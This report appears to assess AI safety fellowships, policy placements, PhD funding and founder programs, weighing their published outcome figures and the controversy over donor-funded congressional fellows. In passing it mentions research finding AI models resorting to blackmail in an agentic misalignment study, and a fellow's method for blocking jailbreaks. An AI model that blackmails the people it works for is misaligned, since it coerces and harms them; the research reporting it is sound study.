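| June 2026 | Anthropic's job posting | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" produced papers | 25–50% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic's announcement | Over 65% have published work, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined full-time to work on safety |

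The wording of each outcome affects what it counts. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and "published work" might include a software tool or a blog post. A fellow can also receive a job offer without joining the company. It is unclear whether the autumn figures include fellows on capabilities projects.

Even so, both rates have probably fallen since the first cohort. If that cohort had 10 to 15 people, as planned, one person would change its rates by 7 to 10 percentage points, so its results were a poor guide to a program with 200. A growing program may also have to accept weaker applicants or rely on less experienced mentors, and the company may not have enough suitable jobs for many more fellows. Anthropic has not published anything showing how much each factor contributed.

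Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. The July 2026 cohort was due to finish in November, but Anthropic published its autumn figures before an application deadline in October, and the 65% appears to include everyone who had taken part by then. Suppose that 140 of 200 fellows finished long enough ago to publish and 80% of them have, while 30% of the other 60 have published so far. In total, 130 of the 200 (112 plus 18) would have published, so the program could report 65% even if every cohort eventually published at the same rate as the first.

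The delay explains less of the fall in hiring, because the hiring figure covers "past cohorts" and may leave out current fellows. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of fellows in each cohort and their outcomes six months after finishing.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's fellowship is for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, including people from social science, privacy and cybersecurity. Its priorities include testing models for safety, preventing severe misuse and overseeing AI agents. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, a mentor and credits for OpenAI's API, and they can work at Constellation or remotely. Each fellow is expected to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by February 2027.

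OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25, 2026. It does not appear to have announced who they are or how many it chose, although the program was due to begin in September.

Press coverage in April focused on the timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the announcement on social media hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow and Marantz found that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from destroying humanity), a representative of the company asked what they meant by the term and said it was "not, like, a thing".

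OpenAI had created one of those teams, Superalignment, in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic, which has listed him as a potential mentor for its own fellows. OpenAI disbanded another successor team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, two months before it announced the fellowship.

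The timing looks bad, but it does not show that OpenAI created the fellowship in response to the article, because a program with fixed dates, a partner organization and an application form takes weeks to prepare. OpenAI could still have chosen that day to announce it. The Next Web also makes the more serious criticism that the fellowship keeps safety researchers at a distance and does nothing to rebuild the internal teams. Fellows cannot use the company's internal systems and leave after five months, so they cannot do what those teams did.

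OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web published its story. The company presents the fellowship as support for independent research and has not described it as a substitute for internal work. But OpenAI gained some credit for supporting safety research when it announced the program, months before any fellow started.

### Google DeepMind and company residencies

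Google DeepMind does not appear to run a safety fellowship, but its safety researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, mentor fellows in London through MATS. Its *Student Researcher Program* is open to students enrolled in a degree, who work at a Google office for 12 to 24 weeks, at least four days a week. Google considers them for teams across its AI research, on projects that Opportunities for Africans describes as "aligned to company priorities". A student might get a safety project but is not guaranteed one. Google DeepMind also helps fund eight-week placements at the University of Cambridge, where students work with university researchers on AI in general.

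AI companies ran residencies before they ran safety fellowships. Google started a year-long residency in 2016 that taught deep learning to people from other fields, and OpenAI later ran a six-month program with a similar purpose, but neither was specifically about safety.

The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until November 22, 2026, is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very senior engineers who want to work on AI safety. They do not need a background in machine learning, and the program sets aside time for them to study it. Anthropic argues that as models improve, deciding what is worth doing matters most in research, and that senior people from other fields are often already good at this. Residents nevertheless work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. They stay for six weeks to six months, preferably in the company's San Francisco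 offices, and are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a job posting from autumn 2026, is aimed at experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. It pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, compared with the safety fellows' $65,000, and requires a PhD (finished or nearly so) or equivalent experience. The safety fellows are outsiders who study safety with public tools, whereas these fellows work inside the company and can use its internal tools for testing models. Part of their job is to improve Claude's reasoning in their own subject, for example by writing difficult ethical cases or problems in economic modelling.

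### Mentors, independence and hiring

Mentors at these companies know about problems in models that outsiders have not seen, and they can put a fellow's results to use. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) using only a handful of example attacks. Anthropic says this method became a key part of its safeguards for models that need its stricter "ASL-3" protections. A fellow in an independent program might have invented the same method, but would probably have had more trouble getting a company to adopt it.

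OpenAI has not yet shown that its fellows will have this kind of influence. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, points out that the company gave no details of how it would use their findings in product decisions. Fellows in such programs typically have no authority over what a company releases.

Money for computing is a weaker reason to prefer a company program. Anthropic provides $15,000 a month, nearly twice what MATS offers, which helps fellows who want to train models. But Astra's research budget is about the same as Anthropic's, and since company fellows mostly use public models, any program with enough funding could pay for the same experiments.

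The main drawback for fellows is that the company decides which questions they can choose from. Anthropic wants projects that fit its own research priorities, so its mentors are unlikely to propose a study of whether the company should have released a particular model. Fellows have published unwelcome findings about AI models, such as the blackmail in the agentic misalignment project, but such findings also support Anthropic's case that safety research is necessary. A conclusion that the company itself had been careless would be a better test of a fellow's independence. Neither company has explained in its announcements who would decide whether a fellow could publish that conclusion, and a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to avoid the subject.

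Fellows without access to a company's internal systems are more independent in one way, because they have fewer company secrets to protect and other researchers can repeat experiments that use public models. However, they cannot check the company's public claims about unreleased models.

If Anthropic's 35% hiring rate applies to all 200 fellows, the company has hired at least 70 of them, a large number for a field that had little more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Nonprofits that test the companies' models need many of the same people, and few can match the pay. These nonprofits may be worse off even if a safety job at Anthropic is a good outcome, which some people in the field dispute.

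Anthropic has not answered this objection directly, but it argued at launch that the field needed a broader pool of researchers. It also says it has helped many other fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. These points answer the objection well for fellows who came from outside the field, as Anthropic intended for the pilot, but less well for those who would otherwise have joined a nonprofit. Anthropic has not published what its fellows were doing before they applied.

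People it hires can still contribute to other programs. Alex Cloud, who worked on subliminal learning as a fellowship project, is now one of Team Shard's mentors at MATS.

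## Policy and governance fellowships

Policy fellowships prepare people to work on the laws, standards and government decisions that affect AI. Research fellowships, such as those at GovAI and IAPS, teach people to write policy analysis under a supervisor. Placement fellowships, such as Horizon in Washington and Talos in Brussels, train people and then pay for them to work in a government office or a think tank. Research fellows usually publish their work, while placement fellows advise a host organization that decides what to do with their advice.

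### Research fellowships at GovAI and IAPS

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held its 2026 summer fellowship in London from June 8 to August 28. Applicants answered written questions and took an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. Those who did well went on to a paid work test and then an interview. GovAI has no degree requirement, but it expects most strong candidates to have relevant graduate study, research or professional experience. It looks for clear writing, even-handedness and good judgment about which questions to pursue.

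Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with a supervisor, whom they meet every week. Research managers help them decide what to produce, from a journal article to an op-ed. GovAI pays fellows £12,000 for the three months and helps with travel. Unlike MATS, it can sponsor British visas. *GovAI's DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a second program that ran in Washington the same summer.

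The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) attracts many mid-career people. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, 10 of them senior fellows. The group includes a former senior US Army official and a Marine Corps pilot, but also a second-year undergraduate. Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and came to IAPS from a GovAI fellowship, where he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI.

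IAPS fellows plan their projects with a mentor and the fellowship's coordinator. Some projects go well beyond research. Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026) mentions fellows who briefed senior officials, organized a conference for 200 people, or helped start new policy organizations. RAND, a large American think tank, has its own fellowship in technology and security policy and hosts fellows from Horizon.

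### Horizon's placements in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort. Applications closed on August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, after interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.

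The new fellows will train part-time and online from January to March 2027, while keeping their jobs or finishing their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, and the training ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach the offices they would like to join, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Most receive several offers. They usually start work in the summer, when Horizon begins paying them, but the host office directs and supervises their work.

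| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | At least 3 years, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years, including leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |

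Fellows also receive $17,000 toward benefits, and some can renew for a second term. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the pay should not be high enough to attract people who would never accept a government salary afterward.

Fellows can serve a second term in a different kind of office. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who was to start at a think tank, then move to the executive branch. According to *Senior Program Associate*, an early 2026 job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the institute had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35, its largest cohort so far.

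Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. It does not give the number of alumni or say how long after the fellowship it counted them. Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a copy of the previous year's call, gives a figure of 100%, which includes people who went to graduate school. The policy and government jobs do not necessarily involve AI, since many fellows work on biotechnology.

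Horizon also advertises a matching rate of nearly 100%, but this measures only the share of fellows who find a host for the job Horizon pays for. Zwetsloot says Horizon selects people willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run, so even the 90% partly reflects whom it admits. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier evaluation for donors, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but considered it too early to judge the effect on their careers.

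GovAI's call for fellows lists governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities among the places its alumni have gone, but it gives no placement rates, so readers can't tell how many alumni found no policy job.

### Talos and its 70%

Talos trains about 50 people a year for policy careers in Europe. They take an eight-week online course with weekly readings and guest speakers, then spend a week in Brussels meeting officials and other policy professionals. Talos matches the strongest fellows with paid placements of four to six months, mostly in Brussels. *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, a call published under the program's former name, offered €2,000 a month during the placement. Talos has added a program for people further into their careers, which pays €5,000 a month and takes applications until December 6, 2026.

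Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, a donation appeal from November 2025, reports that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) had moved into "roles directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". The roles include jobs at the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute and more than a dozen think tanks. The 2026 audit of 17 programs found the 58 figure nowhere else. The appeal does not specify whether alumni still held these jobs, or whether placements that Talos paid for could be counted.

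The 83 also seem to exclude some graduates, since the same appeal mentions a network of more than 100 alumni. In an earlier appeal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad reports 66 graduates and an intake of 40 to 50 a year, so another full year would have brought the total to between 106 and 116. Perhaps Talos left out people who had finished too recently to have found a job. That would be reasonable, but Talos should tell donors. With 58 successes out of 106 graduates, the rate would be 55%, although some of those left out may also have found relevant jobs.

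Talos says a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours independently validated its success, with employers ranking it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. The survey is good evidence that employers like Talos fellows, but it does not confirm the 58 jobs.

### The dispute over fellows in Congress

In a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to require licenses for companies developing advanced AI, and his office had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

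Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board.

Critics objected to the arrangement. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

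Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic into philanthropy.

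A document that Bordelon found complicates this reply. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship did not include this language.

Bordelon did not show that any fellow had changed a bill on a funder's behalf, and the Senate offices that commented said that senators and senior staff were in charge. But a funder doesn't need to give instructions if a program attracts people who already share its concerns. Stretton's objection is also hard to rebut with evidence of the fellows' good behavior, because conflict-of-interest rules are meant to work without proof of what influenced someone's advice. Horizon could satisfy Skaggs more easily. It already listed fellows and their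 hosts on its website, but Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share of its funding came from Open Philanthropy.

### The rules on outside pay

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other outside organizations, which usually continue to pay them. The government sometimes reimburses these organizations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown University paid Ben Buchanan while he worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and that the government reimbursed the university every month. The Act's text concerns federal agencies, and the House and Senate have their own ethics rules, although Bordelon says the Act also covers fellows in Congress.

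In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, asked four agencies for records of AI staff hired under the Act. He complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. This is a sound criticism of the Act, whatever one thinks of Horizon, because the public cannot judge conflicts of interest without knowing who has been assigned where.

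Cruz also targeted GovAI, which hosts a research fellowship. That November he asked the Justice Department to look into whether it should have registered as a foreign agent. FedScoop reports that he cited GovAI's comments on American AI policy, its testimony to a Senate forum and a conference it was organizing with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

### Placements under the Trump administration

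Horizon has continued to place people with both parties. The Washington Examiner's autumn 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken Horizon fellows.

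By then the argument had moved from licensing to limits on selling advanced chips to China, limits that many effective altruists support. Two fellows had worked on these export controls, according to Horizon's profiles. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another fellow, introduced a bill to give American chip buyers priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

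Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so part of the objection still applies.

By September 2026, several administration officials had attacked effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quoted a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) discussed groups including the Tarbell Center, whose fellowship trains journalists to cover AI and places them in newsrooms. For journalists, the worry is that a donor could shape coverage of an industry in which it has an interest.

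Horizon's 2027 call, which closed before the Pentagon's post, still offered places in the executive branch. Horizon was running a separate program to get experienced people into executive offices as quickly as possible. The matching period next spring will show whether agencies have become more reluctant to accept its fellows.

Congress still has little expertise of its own. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Republican, plans to recruit an AI fellow to his personal staff for the next Congress. Direct hiring would avoid much of the dispute. Zwetsloot has said he hopes government will eventually have enough permanent experts to make programs like his unnecessary. For now, Congress also gets help from outside programs other than Horizon, one of which placed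 15 technologists in congressional offices in 2026, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

Talos has a similar problem in Europe. It says some governments and think tanks hesitate to accept fellows funded by a single American donor, and that others cannot under their own rules. In its 2025 appeal, it sought €200,000 from other donors, mainly to pay for government placements.

### Judging people whose work is confidential

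A policy fellow's work can be harder to credit and evaluate than a technical fellow's paper, which has named authors and results that other researchers can test. A policy memo may never leave the office, and many people can change a bill before it passes. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of Horizon's first year, Zwetsloot mentioned a fellow who helped run the government's program of free COVID tests and masks. He expected many of the other benefits to be more "nebulous and long-term".

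Horizon could not easily measure its success by legislation even if it knew what its fellows had contributed. It says it takes no policy positions, so it has no basis for counting one bill as a success and another as a failure. Claiming credit for a bill would also strengthen the case against letting donors pay congressional staff. Employment figures avoid these problems, but donors who care about catastrophic risk must still guess how much a better-informed office will reduce it.

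Entry also depends on citizenship, work authorization and location, which matter less in research. According to Rutgers University, Horizon fellows must be eligible to work in the United States and live in the Washington area during their placement. Many executive branch jobs also require citizenship, and some require a security clearance. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because important jobs are closed to others. A talented researcher from India could therefore spend a summer at GovAI and publish a paper on American policy, but would have much more trouble getting a job carrying out that policy.

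General skills such as writing, explaining and working with colleagues matter more in these jobs than in most technical research. While hiring for a Georgetown think tank, Zwetsloot found it easier to teach policy people the basics of AI than to risk hiring technical experts with no policy experience. He started Horizon partly to help those experts get into policy work. Horizon still expects applicants to know their subject, but it has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. Moran will consider candidates with a background in AI, policy research or national security as his AI fellow.

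## PhD funding, research residencies and programs for founders

Some people entering AI safety need little teaching. They already have a research topic or an organization they want to start, but they lack money, a workspace or a co-founder. Doctoral funding, residencies and founder programs provide these and mostly leave the work to the recipient.

### Doctoral funding and its conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for strong regulation of AI, runs PhD fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* provide tuition and fees for five years, a living stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British or Canadian universities, and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* pay $80,000 a year. Its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*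 pays the same stipend as the technical PhD fellowships.

FLI considers it harmful to work, even on safety, for a company that is racing to build AGI without pushing for strong binding regulation, and it names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Technical fellows must pledge that if they join such a company within two years of finishing, they will give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and FLI agree on. The pledge sets no end date for the donations, but fellows who wait two years before joining owe nothing.

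FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". The pledge probably makes a job at these companies less tempting. It may also deter students who want to keep that option, so even if few fellows join the companies, the pledge may not have changed anyone's mind.

FLI names 15 technical PhD fellows, with eight in the class of 2022 and two in the class of 2025. One fellow, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where her lab studies topics such as whether AI agents cooperate or exploit one another. Three others worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI models on human feedback. FLI lists fellows' publications, but not how many fellows finished their degrees or where they work. It is not taking applications in fall 2026 while it reconsiders the program and has given no date for reopening.

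Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used to offer nearly identical support. According to GradFund's *Open Philanthropy Project*, its AI Fellowship paid tuition and fees through the fifth year of a PhD, plus a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) invited students who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a focus of their work, including those who already had funding. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists grants totaling about $8.7 million for five classes, from 2018 to 2022, and none after that.

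The last class had 11 students and cost Open Philanthropy about $1.84 million, or $167,000 each. That figure understates the cost of a doctorate because FLI paid half for some of the students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). Five people appear on both funders' lists for that year, so adding the lists together would overcount the students supported. One former fellow, Adam Gleave, later co-founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*.

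The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI agents and people can avoid conflict with one another. Most of its fellows receive budgets for conferences and computing, but no living stipend. The exceptions are its "Scholars", whom it ranked in the top 1% of applicants. The foundation raises their income to $40,000 a year for up to three years, so a student with a $25,000 university stipend would get another $15,000. It renews the award each year if the student still works on cooperative AI, even if the project has changed. The foundation generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person, which rules out much ordinary alignment research.

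Coefficient Giving also pays for graduate study through a broader program, *Career development and transition funding*, which accepts applicants from any country at any career stage and asks for a proposal of no more than 250 words. The program is intended for people who could not otherwise find enough money, or whose existing funding would restrict their research. Recipients must report other income, which can reduce the grant.

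| Funding | Support for living costs | Main condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin PhD Fellowship | $40,000 a year, plus tuition for five years | Research on existential safety, and the pledge on company jobs | Paused |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | $40,000 a year, plus tuition through year five | Interest in AI's long-term effects | No class since 2022 |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | Up to $40,000 a year for a few Scholars, for up to three years | Continued work on cooperative AI | Open until December 20 |
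| Coefficient Giving career funding | Depends on the proposal | A plausible plan to reduce catastrophic risk, and a need for the money | Open, with no deadline |

A student who wants full funding for technical safety research has fewer specialist options than in 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is open but narrow in scope. Coefficient Giving's program is flexible, and one recipient, Cecil Abungu, said that without it he would probably have had to take other work to finance his Cambridge PhD. Most other students will have to rely on university funding or a supervisor's grant.

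### Whether to spend five years on a PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) presents Gleave's case for the degree. He thinks the field is short of "research leads", people who can think of new research directions and judge which ones to pursue. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor may recognize a dead end in a weekly meeting, so a student with a good supervisor gets feedback on many more ideas. Students also have several years of funding and considerable freedom. Engineers in companies usually carry out someone else's plan, and independent researchers often have no mentor.

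Gleave does not recommend a PhD for most jobs in AI safety. He thinks engineers learn faster on a good team, and that universities do little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. One commenter argued that many supervisors teach bad methods, obscure writing and sometimes even fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but said that even a mediocre PhD teaches habits he often finds missing in AI safety research, such as comparing results with a baseline and repeating experiments.

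*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues against a doctorate because it takes three to seven years and machine learning has relatively little regard for credentials. It points out that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These examples show that a doctorate is not necessary, but not how most people fare without one.

The most difficult objection to a PhD is now the time it takes. Gleave thought a PhD would look unattractive to anyone who expected transformative AI within five years, but much better to someone who expected it in ten. In a May 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Someone applying for a PhD this month would normally start in fall 2027 and finish around 2032.

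A commenter on Gleave's post noted that "within ten years" is different from "in ten years", because AI that might arrive in nine years might also arrive in one. Another replied that research does not have to be useful in every scenario, and that a PhD that made someone's research three times as valuable could be worth doing even if it left less time for that research.

A simple model can test that reply. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and that human safety research loses its value when it does. Let *h* be the number of years until the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%. If a student contributes nothing during a five-year PhD, the degree is worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of their later research by at least

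2^(5/*h*)

To be worthwhile, the PhD has to make the research 1.4 times as valuable if *h* is ten years, and 5.7 times as valuable if *h* is two years, which roughly matches Clark's estimate. A threefold improvement is enough only if *h* is more than about three years.

But PhD students do research, and some work on safety from the start. If a student's work during the degree is half as valuable as what they would have done in a job, the required improvement with a two-year *h* falls from 5.7 to about 3.3. If it is equally valuable, the field loses nothing from the PhD. What a student works on in the first two years can therefore matter more than the length of the degree. The model also leaves out the field's growth, which favors starting early because one more researcher would probably make less difference in a larger field. If the field grew by 40% a year, it would be more than five times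 as large after five years.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that people often have better reasons than AI timelines for choosing a path other than a PhD, though it concedes that academics have more trouble working on the most advanced models. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for students starting in 2025, notes that applying takes between a few days and a few weeks and costs about $80 per university. Applicants can decide months later whether to go, and students can leave if something better comes up, though leaving may upset their supervisor.

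A five-year PhD is now hard to justify as training alone for someone who already has a good safety job. But a funded place with a supervisor who works on safety still looks attractive to people who would otherwise do independent research without support, even if they expect to leave before finishing.

### Residencies for researchers and generalists

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is for people who already work full time on AI safety or something close to it. Fellows spend three to six months in Berkeley on their own work. The *Visiting Fellowship* covers travel, housing, meals and office space, and takes a new cohort each quarter. The program has little structure. *Visiting Fellow*, a listing for the winter 2025–26 round, lists talks, social events, research feedback and 24-hour access to an office shared with more than 100 researchers and staff.

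Constellation's Visiting Fellows program mainly gives visitors access to people they would not otherwise meet. *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation (due June 13)* says the program is for people who have not spent much time in the office before, and that it aims to help people outside the San Francisco Bay Area get to know the community there. LISA offers something similar in London, with desks for independent researchers and small organizations.

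Working near other researchers is supposed to make chance conversations possible, like those that kept two MATS fellows from pursuing ideas that others were already working on. People also hear about jobs this way and can find out whether they work well with someone before starting a project together.

Much of the public evidence for this comes from people who like the offices. For example, Constellation quotes Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, who says that "every lunch sparks rich discussions about AI's future". But Constellation chose the testimonials, and rich discussions don't necessarily lead to better research.

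A 2024 survey of MATS alumni offers somewhat better evidence. It received replies from 72 people in the first four cohorts, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 63% had met a research collaborator through the program. Peers were rated the most valuable part of the program, or a significant part of its value, by 82% of respondents, and mentorship by 72%. One alumnus had joined the LISA office after MATS and made many more connections there. But 15% of respondents had made no connections of the kinds MATS asked about, and alumni with little to report may have been less likely to reply.

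None of this shows how much of the benefit depends on sharing a building. Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones would give clearer evidence here than for programs that train beginners, because both groups would already have jobs in the field.

The Generator Residency is for generalists who run programs, manage projects or start organizations. Constellation and Kairos planned it for 15 to 30 people from June 15 to August 28, 2026, and offered $6,000 a month, housing, travel and a project budget. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort. Some residents supported university groups or built a directory of people looking for work in the field, while others worked as chiefs of staff at new organizations.

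Residents had to choose their own projects. They spent the first few weeks writing and revising pitches, with advice from people who had run organizations, and then carried out the projects alone or in groups. Constellation and Kairos could let selected residents continue for another three months. They hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time positions within 12 months of the program's end, so they cannot fully judge the program until August 2027.

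### Getting an organization started

Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton are running Lateral Workshop, a Generator project that offers a three-day program for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. The residency gave them a salary, advice and an office before they had an organization that could apply for a grant. A project like theirs can become independent, join an existing organization or end with the residency. Running one workshop is a fairly cheap way to test demand for a second, but the founders still need someone to pay for it.

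Several programs support founders. Constellation's incubator offers new organizations office space, operational support and introductions. Constellation has also advertised four months of funding, though its homepage no longer lists this. Catalyze Impact helps people start AI safety organizations, and Seldon Lab works with startups that hope to make money from AI safety work. A company with something to sell can raise money from investors, but a nonprofit usually needs money from one of a small number of philanthropic funders.

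Funders sometimes design an organization and then look for someone to run it. A founder recruited this way has a good chance of getting a first grant, but may have less freedom to change the plan. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows work as junior grantmakers on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and their tasks may include working out what new organizations the field needs.

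Research programs have also produced founders, often without intending to. MATS alumni founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Timaeus, which studies how models change during training. In the 2024 survey, one alumnus wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Another had organized two conferences on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind much of Timaeus's work, and thought they probably would not have happened in any form without MATS. This answer does not establish whether Timaeus would exist without MATS.

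Founders know best how they met their colleagues and when they decided to start, but they are less sure what they would have done otherwise. Apollo's founders might have started a similar organization a year later, or joined another one and done much the same work. The statement about Apollo is therefore good evidence that MATS affected when and how Apollo began, but weaker evidence that nobody would have done similar work without MATS.

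### Does the field undervalue founders?

In late 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that AI safety cannot grow without more people starting organizations, and that the field's status hierarchy "seems to reward technical prestige over building infrastructure". Many of the best-known founders also do research, which may lead ambitious newcomers to imitate their research rather than start organizations. Some people feared that faster growth would bring in weaker entrants, but Kidd replied that grantmakers and selective programs could keep their standards high.

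Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and has evaluated many grant applications, agreed that many more people should start organizations, but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. If growth were the only goal, he wrote, people could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire plenty of people, but he thinks that would often do harm. He considers the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind the most obvious examples of AI safety founders, followed by those of Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for training AI models.

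Habryka's main objection is that AI safety organizations get weaker feedback on whether their work is useful. An ordinary startup that makes something useless usually runs out of customers, but an AI safety organization can keep going as long as a funder likes it, or find customers by selling something that makes AI more powerful. Habryka expects that young people encouraged to found "something in AI safety" will by default build training environments loosely related to safety and sell them to the large companies, though he is not confident that this would make things much worse. He would prefer founders who have thought hard about the problem and shown it by publishing their ideas, or who have spent a long time with a mentor who has.

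He also doubts that programs can simply filter out weak applicants. People who believe the field owes them a place may learn to imitate whatever evaluators reward, making it harder to recognize strong applicants. Kidd answered that MATS had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards.

Kidd gave different examples of founders' organizations, including Redwood Research, METR, GovAI and Apollo. He knew of only two startups from AI safety that sold training environments or data, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that selling environments and data had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within one or two years.

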